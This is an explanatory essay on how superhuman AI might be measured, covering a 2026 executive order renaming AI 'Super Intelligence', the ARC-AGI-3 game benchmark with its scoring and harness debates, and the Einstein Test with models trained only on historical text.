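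A total score like the one Hendrycks and colleagues use would hide the failures in a different way. Each area counts for 10 points, so a system with perfect scores in nine areas and zero in the tenth would get 90, the same as a system that scores 9 in all ten. The two would be useful for very different jobs. If the first system could not store memories, it would have to be told everything again each day, which would be a serious problem in an employee but not in a translator.

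A cognitive profile avoids this by reporting every faculty separately, which is more informative than a total. Under Burnell and colleagues' scheme, a system that falls below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system could therefore be superhuman in nine faculties and still be less general than an ordinary adult. Genewein and colleagues' definition would also exclude such a system, since it requires a superintelligence to be ahead on virtually everything.

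Goldfeder and colleagues expect good systems to specialise, so an uneven profile would not trouble them. They care whether the system can learn the 100 tasks it fails. If it could master each of them in an afternoon, a test of current performance would greatly understate its ability. If it could never learn them, users would need another system. The best reason to measure adaptation is that a human percentile shows that a gap exists but not whether the system can close it.

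However, the speed of learning can also vary between tasks. A system might pick up a new programming language in minutes but make no progress in judging philosophical arguments. To describe its learning speed with one number, a tester would again have to choose tasks and decide how much each one counts. These are the hardest decisions in the levels scheme, and dropping the comparison with humans doesn't remove them. Current performance also still matters, because a patient in an emergency department needs a system that can already make the diagnosis. A claim of general superhuman ability would be more convincing with a profile of both learning speed and current performance.

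### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that instructs federal agencies to replace the terms "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order's stated reason, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), is that today's leading systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, so the old name no longer fits. Trump called the new name "a much more accurate term".

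The order defines Super Intelligence as anything that counts as artificial intelligence under existing federal law. That law covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by humans. Spam filters and film recommenders would therefore count as Super Intelligence, as would Siri, which DeepMind placed at the Competent level among narrow systems. The definition specifies no human reference group, tasks or level of performance, so it gives no basis for a test of superhuman ability.

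Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves the existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended in late November, and Giella's article of 6 December still gives the definition borrowed from the older law.

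Agencies have mostly complied, though not consistently. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement standards, titles its AI topic page *Super intelligence* (2017). The institute last changed the page the day after the order, and the page still links to its "AI Risk Management Framework". Giella found both terms on a State Department page and in a Department of Energy announcement. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

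Ted Lieu, a member of Congress from California, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for language models that are close to "the high bar of super intelligence" or have reached it, but he did not say where that bar is. The definition could soon matter in law, because Senator Bernie Sanders called in early December for a ban on superintelligence. A ban that used the order's definition would outlaw spam filters, while one that used Genewein and colleagues' definition would require a court to know what tens of thousands of experts could have achieved in ten years with the technology of 2010.

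## ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks benchmarks should measure how efficiently a system learns something new, while most measure what it can already do. ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the series, gives a system simple video games that it has never seen. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the score depends on how many moves the system needs to win.

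### Skill and the learning of skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks. The measure has to account for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. A high level of skill doesn't show that a system learns well, because a developer can produce skill by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice.

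Suppose two programs reach the same strength at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent, provided that neither started with knowledge of similar games. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is based on much the same idea but has no unit for learning speed, which ARC-AGI-3 measures by counting moves.

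The first two versions of ARC-AGI used static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, suspects that language models eventually learned to solve these puzzles through practice. In an example from the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours, but its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code ARC-AGI uses. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, which leaves it little to learn during the test.

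### How the games work

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The designers assumed only knowledge they expect everyone to have, such as that objects persist, things fall, and some things pursue goals. They avoided letters, numbers and conventions like green meaning "go". They also tried to make every game different from the others and from existing video games. To check whether two games were too similar, they asked whether one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

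ARC Prize published 25 of the 135 games for people to try. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its annual competition. The private games have different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less.

### What "humans score 100%" means

The foundation paid members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. In total, 486 people tried 414 candidate games. They had one attempt at each game, and the organisers did not mention AI. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

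The claim that humans can solve every game is therefore about the group. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that all ten people who played one public game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. Across all 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded, so a typical person who played every game would fail many of them.

### The score and its ceiling

For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of moves and takes the median. (With an even number of people, it takes the higher of the two middle counts.) This baseline describes a typical successful player, because people who got stuck don't count. The system's score for a level it completes is

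S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the system's number of moves. Only moves that affect the game count, so a system can think for as long as it likes between them.

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 moves. A system that takes 40 has a ratio of 0.5 and scores 25%. One that takes 25 scores 64%, and one that takes 20 scores 100%. Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error more heavily. Without it, the system that took 40 moves would score 50%. A system that takes 10 moves has a ratio of 2, which the formula caps at 1.15, so finishing in two moves would earn no more. ARC Prize gives the resulting score as 115%, although the formula as printed squares the capped ratio, which would give 132%.

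Later levels count for more when ARC Prize combines the levels into a score for the game:

E = min(Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l / Σₗ₌₁ⁿ l, Σₗ₌₁ⁿ l × Sₗ / Σₗ₌₁ⁿ l)

Here n is the number of levels, k is the number completed, and level l has weight l. In a five-level game, the weights add up to 15. A system that matches the baseline on four levels but takes twice as many moves on the fifth scores (10 + 5 × 0.25)/15, or 75%. If it instead earned 115% on each of the first four, it would score 85%. The first part of the formula caps a game's score at the weighted share of levels completed, so a system that finishes only three levels gets at most 6/15, or 40%. The final result is the average over all games.

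A lead on one level can therefore make up for a weak result on another, but the total cannot exceed 100%. A system that learns every game in half as many moves as the human baseline gets the same total as one that matches the baseline. The score can show that a system has caught up with the typical successful player, but not how far ahead it is.

ARC Prize introduced the cap on level scores so that one lucky shortcut would not distort the average. It could still report uncapped move counts, which would distinguish between systems well beyond the human level. Those counts have a limit too, because even a player who knew all the rules could not beat a level's shortest solution.

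### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, at 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, again on the adapted setup. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

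Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score in the foundation's December results, at 81.2%. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had reported that model's score as 79%.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not reported |
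| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's table of best scores. The table does not list the setup, but the score is too far above the model's standard score to have come from the standard setup. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so differences of a point or two mean little. The standard setup also changed slightly in June, when ARC Prize reworded the instructions to encourage models to carry notes forward, according to its post on Opus 4.8.

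Move counts show whether a model has overtaken people, which a score near 100% does not. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the model, using the adapted setup and maximum reasoning, took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people even after learning to win, but once a model had worked out how a game functioned, it usually played about as efficiently as a person.

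GPT-6 Astra was therefore superhuman at learning these games, measured in moves against the typical member of the public who completed each level. This is a weaker claim than saying it beat the fastest player, and it leaves out cost. That run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted.

### The model or the model with its setup

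The two setups differ mainly in what the model retains between moves. Models like GPT-6 Astra reason privately before they reply. The standard setup discards this reasoning after each move, so the model keeps only the notes it writes in its reply. GPT-6 Astra's notes were very compact, such as "extend8 to3" for changing the length of a coloured part. The adapted setup preserves the private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long.

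OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI explains that its models learn during training to rely on their earlier reasoning, which they also keep in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. ARC Prize's software discarded that reasoning and cut off the oldest history, so GPT-5.6 Sol had trouble building on its discoveries. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it used the same settings for everyone to make comparisons fair. Since September, ARC Prize has reported both kinds of score.

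Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard setup at maximum effort. On the standard setup, the model scored 35.2% with no reasoning but only 17.5% with a little, possibly because without private reasoning it did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which that setup kept.

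Every score on this test comes from a model with some software, including the 99.9% that The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes to the software. The standard setup is also a choice, and it resembles asking a person to play while forgetting everything after each move except a few written notes. ARC Prize's human players had no notepad but kept their memories, so the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people. The advantage of the standard setup is that it treats all models alike, and ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. The choice also affects the ranking, since Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the adapted one.

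When software contains strategies for the games, some of the credit for a model's score belongs to the people who wrote the software. ARC Prize tested software from Duke University whose designers had worked with three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a further game the model scored 0% with or without it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got about 99% on the public games from Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 without changing either model. Their software makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They ran Opus 4.8 first, then ran Fable 5 on the games where Opus 4.8 scored below 80, and kept the higher score. With the standard setup, Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on the semi-private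 games.

Good software can also make up for a smaller model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model, one graphics card and no internet access. The system saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files it can consult later. The competition uses different games from the tests of commercial models, so the scores are not directly comparable.

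### Objections to the test

Some early critics thought that ARC Prize had overstated human performance. In the forum thread *ARC-AGI-3*, started by lairv, they objected that the baseline was the second-best player on each level and that the "regular people" had signed up to solve puzzles. The foundation answers that it did not select anyone for skill at puzzles. In April it also replaced the second-best player with the median, because one lucky early choice could set an unreasonably strict baseline, and raised the cap for each level from 100% to 115%, because strong players could lose points for a single poor level. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

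Another objection is that the games may measure a talent for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues about Chollet's approach. *DiG-bench* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It rewrote five of the public games as text, keeping the logic as close to the original as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, needed 29 steps per level on these versions, while people needed 47. The visual form of the games may therefore have caused much of the model's difficulty. However, five games is a small sample, and the text versions could not reproduce inherently spatial puzzles.

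Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, which would help explain the rapid gains. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls targeted training a plausible reason for Opus 5's jump to 30.2%, which Anthropic had not explained. It also reports that independent tests suggested smaller gains. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising them, but not from practising on thousands of imitations. If that happened, the score would partly reflect practice, which Chollet's definition is supposed to discount.

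ARC-AGI-3's most serious limitation for detecting superhuman ability is that its designers removed any game that fewer than two people could finish. As a result, the test contains no game that only a better-than-human learner could work out. It also assumes human ideas about objects and space. The designers could have included harder games without needing human judges, because each game's program determines whether the player has won.

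ARC Prize deliberately excluded such games. It looks for tasks that people can learn and AI systems can't, and designs a new test when the gap closes. Chollet also argued in 2019 that general AI should be compared with human intelligence and should start from similar basic knowledge. The foundation does not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, and points out that the games are small and predictable, with fixed goals, unlike most real-world problems. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones.

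## The Einstein Test: rediscovering known breakthroughs

In the Einstein Test, a system learns only what people knew before a great discovery, and examiners then see whether it can make the discovery itself. As in ARC-AGI-3, where the designers know how each game works and the system has to work it out, the examiners can check the result because they already know the answer. But the task is much closer to open-ended discovery than a game or an exam question is.

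Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) proposed this test in *The Einstein Test* as a way to find out whether an approach to AI could lead to superintelligence. In May 2026 the computer scientists David Harel and Peter Stone joined them for a shorter article with the same title, which presents it as a test of whether AI can produce transformative science (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026). Several teams have meanwhile trained language models on old text, but none of the attempts described here follows the full procedure.

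### Which discoveries count

The 2025 proposal is about "creative and disruptive insights", which introduce concepts that earlier human knowledge did not contain in any appreciable form and that then significantly change human affairs. Anyone who read everything written before and after such an insight should easily see the difference. The main examples are relativity and calculus. Quantum mechanics also qualifies, although many people developed it over many years, because the definition doesn't require a lone genius or a sudden idea.

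Benrimoh and colleagues exclude discoveries made by chance, such as penicillin, and discoveries made by exhaustive search, such as the periodic table. They think these reveal little about intelligence, and repeating a long search could take too much time. A lucky accident can still be the starting point, if the insight lies in recognising what it means. (The periodic table is a doubtful example of exhaustive search, since Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in it for elements that nobody had found.)

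An insight also needs a clear date, so that examiners can separate what was known before it from what was known after. The 2025 proposal keeps to physics and mathematics because experts in these fields can often show that two differently written theories are equivalent. The 2026 article also mentions evolution, where equivalence would be harder to show.

### The problem Einstein solved

Both versions use special relativity as the example. At the end of the nineteenth century, two successful theories conflicted over the speed of light. In Newton's mechanics, speeds add up, so a person running towards a lamp should meet its light at a higher speed than a person standing still. But James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism give light one fixed speed. Most physicists took this to be its speed through the ether, an invisible substance they thought filled space.

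In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. They split a beam of light, sent the two halves along perpendicular arms and brought them back together. If each arm has length L, light moves at speed c and the Earth moves at speed v, the round trips should take

- (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²) along the direction of motion
- (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²) across it

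The Earth orbits the Sun at about one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the trip along the direction of motion should take longer by about one part in 200 million. Their instrument could detect that, but they did not find the difference they expected. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains that many physicists kept believing in the ether and looked for a reason its effects were hidden. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether become shorter in the direction of travel. If they shrink by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), the two trips take equally long.

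In 1905 Einstein started instead by assuming that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for everyone moving at a steady speed. It follows that a moving clock runs slow by that same factor. A clock travelling at 60% of the speed of light would record eight hours while ten hours passed for someone at rest.

### The procedure, step by step

In the 2025 version, the developers first describe their system and how they will train it. A committee of physicists, historians of science and AI experts checks that nothing in the training favours a particular discovery. The committee announces that the subject is special relativity only after this check, so the developers can't adjust the system to suit it.

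The committee next collects all the knowledge available before Einstein's paper and removes anything later. The system trains on this collection and can consult it during the test. Since human scientists also learn from their senses and from colleagues, the system may receive simulated sensory data or consist of several AIs working together.

The committee then gives the system some unsolved problems of the time. Historians have to reconstruct what Einstein was wondering about before he knew where it would lead. The wording must not hint at a solution, or even suggest that one exists.

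A separate team acts as the system's research assistant. If the system requests a repeat of the Michelson–Morley experiment on a mountain, the team provides the result, because physicists in 1905 could have done that. If it requests that an atomic clock be flown around the world, the team refuses. Such a clock would show that moving clocks run slow, and the system would first have to invent the clock and an aeroplane capable of the trip. The team can also refuse an experiment that would cost far more than the ones behind the original discovery. The 2026 article allows more new methods, and has the team carry out feasible experiments that the system designs.

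The run ends when the system presents a theory or gives up. The system passes if its ideas are equivalent to special relativity or include it. It fails if its theory is wrong or incomplete, or if it gives up. Benrimoh and colleagues want systems to be able to give up because otherwise they might never stop. The test would also limit time, computing power and experiments, but neither version specifies what the limits are.

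### When two theories are the same

Deciding whether a system has passed could be difficult. In the case of special relativity, Lorentz had by 1904 published equations that give essentially the same predictions as Einstein's, while keeping the ether. These equations would be in the training data of a system trained on everything before 1905. If the committee requires only equivalent equations, the system could pass by repeating Lorentz. If it also requires Einstein's interpretation, in which time itself differs between observers, the formal check that made physics attractive would not be enough, and the experts would have to judge whether the system's interpretation matches his.

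Choosing between two interpretations is also easier than inventing one. An earlier system, described in *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes*, searched for formulas that fitted data on how motion slows clocks, but it did not recover Einstein's formula. When researchers supplied both Newtonian and relativistic assumptions, they could use its reasoning component to identify which set explained the data better. The system would still have failed the Einstein Test, which requires a system to come up with the assumptions itself.

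Benrimoh and colleagues suggest that some versions of the test could measure how close a system comes, for example by how accurately it predicts an orbit. This would be more informative than pass or fail, but a system can get a number right for the wrong reason. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity, explains the difference. The astronomer Asaph Hall had already matched it in 1894 by supposing that gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. His prediction for Mercury was nearly perfect, but physicists could learn nothing about curved space from it.

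### What a pass would show

The clearest difference from Turing's game is that examiners judge the system's theory rather than how human it seems. The system can therefore work at any speed and reason in ways no person would. Benrimoh and colleagues argue that a language model may pass Turing's test by imitating people without understanding what it says. Imitation alone would not produce special relativity if nobody had yet written it down. They think that if a system did produce it, people would find it hard to deny the system's creativity without also doubting what is special about human creativity.

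Demis Hassabis proposed his own version of the test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He would train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quotes him: "If that is possible, that would be AGI." 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) attributes to him another version with a 1901 cutoff.

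| Version | Knowledge allowed | Discovery | What a pass would indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benrimoh and colleagues, 2025 | Everything before the discovery | Several, including special relativity | Potential for superintelligence |
| Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026 | Everything before the discovery | Several, including special relativity | Ability to produce transformative science |
| Hassabis, February 2026 | Up to 1911 | General relativity | AGI |
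| Hassabis, as reported in July 2026 | Up to 1901 | Special relativity | Creativity close to that of top scientists |

The 2026 article makes the most modest claim, which is also the one that a pass would best support. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A program that derived general relativity but could do nothing else would not meet that definition, just as AlphaFold does not. Passing his test would be sufficient to establish AGI only if no system could make such a discovery without the other abilities, and nobody has shown that.

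Choosing 1911 also leaves less to discover than it may seem. By then Einstein had published special relativity and his idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. In a 1911 paper he calculated how much the Sun should bend starlight and got about half the value that general relativity gives. The system would still have to work out that matter curves space and time, and find the equations that describe this.

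### Why a modern model can't just forget

The simplest way to run the test would be to tell a current model to answer as if it were 1905. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is connected to the question only through cause and effect. A model that knows about relativity may favour the right approach without ever mentioning the theory.

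Another approach is to disguise the discovery, so that a model has to reconstruct it instead of recalling it. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues do this in *AInstein* by rewriting landmark ideas as puzzles without their usual technical terms.

Relativity, the discovery that gave the Einstein Test its name, is hard to disguise, according to an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026). A language model with 20 billion parameters saw pairs of rival explanations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing theory. The pairs came from three historical episodes, one of them Einstein against Lorentz, and two invented ones. With the original names, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers renamed everything, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. But on relativity it was right in all 12 trials even without the names, because the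 expression 1/√(1 − v²) gave the episode away.

### GPT-1900

The remaining option is to train a new model on old text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, did this in his Machina Mirabilis project, hoping the model would produce quantum theory and both theories of relativity. He trained GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters, on 22 billion tokens, then on physics texts and conversations. Finally, he rewarded it for reasoning about observations that classical physics could not explain. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* gives radioactive decay and the light from hot objects as examples.

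Hla also described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but does not give each one more energy, which is hard to explain if light is a continuous wave. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light delivers its energy in packets, and that the fastest electrons leave with energy

E = hf − W

where f is the light's frequency, h is a constant and W is the energy an electron needs to escape. Violet light has a higher frequency than red, so it can release electrons from a metal on which red light has no effect at any brightness.

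GPT-1900 once answered that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a summary in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 of a *Nature* feature by the science writer Philip Ball. The answer resembles Einstein's packets of light but lacks the link between energy and frequency, so it doesn't predict which light will release electrons. The idea may also have come from the model's training data, since the physicist George Stokes described X-rays in the 1890s as a succession of independent pulses in the ether.

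Hla also gave the model Einstein's lift thought experiment. A person in a closed lift cannot tell whether the lift is standing on Earth or accelerating through empty space. Einstein concluded from this that gravity should bend light. Even with this hint, the model did not produce general relativity. Most of its answers failed, and according to 科技日报 it mainly imitated the language of old physics books without grasping how the phenomena were related.

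The project's cutoffs were also looser than the name suggests. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard base model includes some text from after 1900, and offers a stricter version. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which the physics reasoning models build on, had a training stage that used physics texts dating up to 1905. Those texts could include Max Planck's 1900 proposal that hot objects exchange energy in fixed amounts, which was the starting point for Einstein's work on light. Hla has since released *GPT-1905*, trained on about 40 billion tokens, with a later cutoff that explicitly includes Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory.

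### Talkie-1930 and TypewriterLM

Talkie-1930 is much larger. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. Its cutoff is too late to test whether it could rediscover relativity. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, suggest later targets, such as the helicopter patent of 1935 and Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. They have not reported a rediscovery of any of these, but they tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could learn to program.

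The models saw a few examples of Python, a modern programming language, and had 100 attempts at each new problem. They did far worse than models trained on web text, though larger ones did somewhat better. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best one, Talkie saw a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This was a real but very small step beyond the training text. Levine and colleagues think the answer suggests that the model understands inverse functions.

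In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 onwards. Its 1913 cutoff would suit a test on general relativity. They mention the Einstein Test as a use for such models but have not tried it. Their work is mostly about keeping modern knowledge out, including during the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

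That stage is risky because developers usually train chatbots on answers written by modern people or models. Talkie was trained through conversations with one version of Claude and scores from another, and Levine and colleagues admit that this influenced its behaviour. After this training, a smaller version wrote in the style of internet lists. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted an answer only if its words came from a source passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". Claude wrote some of the questions, and people then checked them.

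### Checking for leaks with 2,344 events

Old collections contain new text in unexpected places, such as a modern introduction to an old book. To check whether such text had affected the models, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 dated events from Wikipedia, covering 1700 to 2025. They first measured how surprising each model found the description of each event:

surprise = total bits of surprise / length in bytes

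If a description is 100 bytes long (about 100 characters) and the model's surprise at its tokens totals 120 bits, the score is 1.2. Dividing by length makes long and short descriptions comparable. The historical models' scores rose around their cutoffs and stayed higher afterwards, while a modern model's scores stayed roughly flat. Levine and colleagues had found a similar rise when they tested Talkie on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*.

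A rise in a model's surprise at years after its cutoff does not prove that its training data excluded later text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a similar test for a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840. Surprise at later years also rose in models of older text without that cutoff, including one trained on a collection that contained the history used in the test.

Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models about the events. They removed descriptions that mentioned a year and kept the 1,744 events that a modern model could explain and date correctly. That model then graded the historical models' answers. To count as strictly correct, an answer had to give the right year and add something true that wasn't in the question. A loosely correct answer didn't need the year. A correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff suggests a leak.

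| Chat model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, loose | Later events, strict | Later events, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Low scores on later events can understate leakage, because the models also score low on the earlier events they were supposed to learn. TypewriterLM's strict score is 6.2% for earlier events and 0.1%, or one event in 1,168, for later ones. If it gets leaked events right as rarely as earlier ones, its training text covered about 0.1/6.2, or 1.6%, of the later events. That estimate is very rough because it depends on a single answer.

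Two of the leaks were the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced them to library records that dated some journals and series by their first volume. A series that began before 1913 could therefore bring in volumes published decades later. Talkie can give information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, and an earlier version could name laws that President Franklin Roosevelt signed.

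A check for leaks that relies on well-known events can easily miss a leak of the discovery being tested. One footnote on relativity in a later edition of a physics textbook could spoil the Einstein Test without helping a model answer questions about Czechoslovakia. Examiners would need to search the training text for the discovery itself, including descriptions that don't use its modern name. The problem will probably get worse as models improve, because a model capable enough to derive relativity may also be better at remembering a footnote.

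### Hints in the questions

A test question can reveal the answer even if the model's training data doesn't contain it. Both versions of the proposal suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But nobody had observed time dilation before Einstein derived it from his theory in 1905, and experiments confirmed it decades later. A physicist in 1904 would have learned the strangest part of the answer from the question, so the example breaks the proposal's own rule against hints.

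Hla's training on contradictions has a similar effect. Rewarding the model for explaining why classical physics fails also teaches it that classical physics does fail, whereas many physicists at the time expected to solve these problems within the existing theory. Selecting the evidence can also help the model, since three puzzling experiments are much more suggestive on one page than among thousands of ordinary results.

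Benrimoh and colleagues rely on historians to find questions that scientists were asking at the time, which would rule out asking about time dilation. But selecting those questions from all the ones being asked would still help the system. The committee could reduce this help by mixing in problems from the same period that led nowhere, so that the system would have to decide which were worth pursuing.

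This decision may be the hardest part of the discovery. Wolf's 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model* argues that breakthroughs come from asking questions nobody else has thought or dared to ask. Wolf was an excellent student who became, in his own view, a mediocre researcher, because he could answer set questions but found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He thinks AI companies are building models of the same kind. He sees even AlphaGo's move 37 as a top student's answer to a question already set by the rules of Go. If examiners supplied the questions, an Einstein Test would miss part of the ability Wolf has in mind, though the system would still have to doubt the account of time in its training text.

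### What failure would show

A system could fail because it lacks creativity or because it has learned too little. The existing models make the second explanation hard to dismiss. Luo and colleagues gave them multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, mostly with four options, so that guessing scores about 25%. On the harder set, GPT-1900 scored 23.9%, TypewriterLM 27.9% and Talkie 35.6%, while Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6%. A model that barely beats guessing at school science was never likely to discover relativity, so its failure says almost nothing about whether language models can make such discoveries. (Some researchers expect them to fail whatever their training, as Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, does.)

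The benchmark may be a little unfair to historical models, because they were trained on older prose. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions from a common-sense test in an older style, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. The score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0% but was still well above TypewriterLM's.

More old text exists, but much of it is in poor condition, and the software that reads it from scanned pages makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on the same works typed out by people. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer software reads more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT.

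Another gap is language, since all three models learned mainly from English, whereas Einstein and Planck published their main papers in German. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from one collection of Harvard library books, and scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13%. The proposal calls for a model with all the knowledge of its time, and none of these models had anything close to that.

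Benrimoh and colleagues accept that a system could fail the test and still make discoveries with today's larger body of knowledge. But they point out that people become experts after reading far less than a language model does, and that human brains worked well when there was little to read. They conclude that how a system learns should matter more than how much text it learns from, and that at least some systems on the way to superintelligence should pass. This argument is reasonable for systems that learn as efficiently as people, but weaker for current language models, which need enormous amounts of text to become capable at all. If a current model passed, that would be strong evidence that it can make discoveries, but a failure would be very weak evidence that it can't.

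Failing the test would not show that a system is worse than people either. Hundreds of physicists knew about the Michelson–Morley result, and for 18 years none of them published special relativity.

### Can success show more than human ability?

The test compares a system with the best human thinkers, so the standard is very high. But passing shows only that the system can match them. Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge this, and infer from a match that the system has the potential to go further. A system that found relativity after a year and one that found it after an hour would both pass. Examiners could distinguish them by reporting time and cost, which the proposal treats only as limits.

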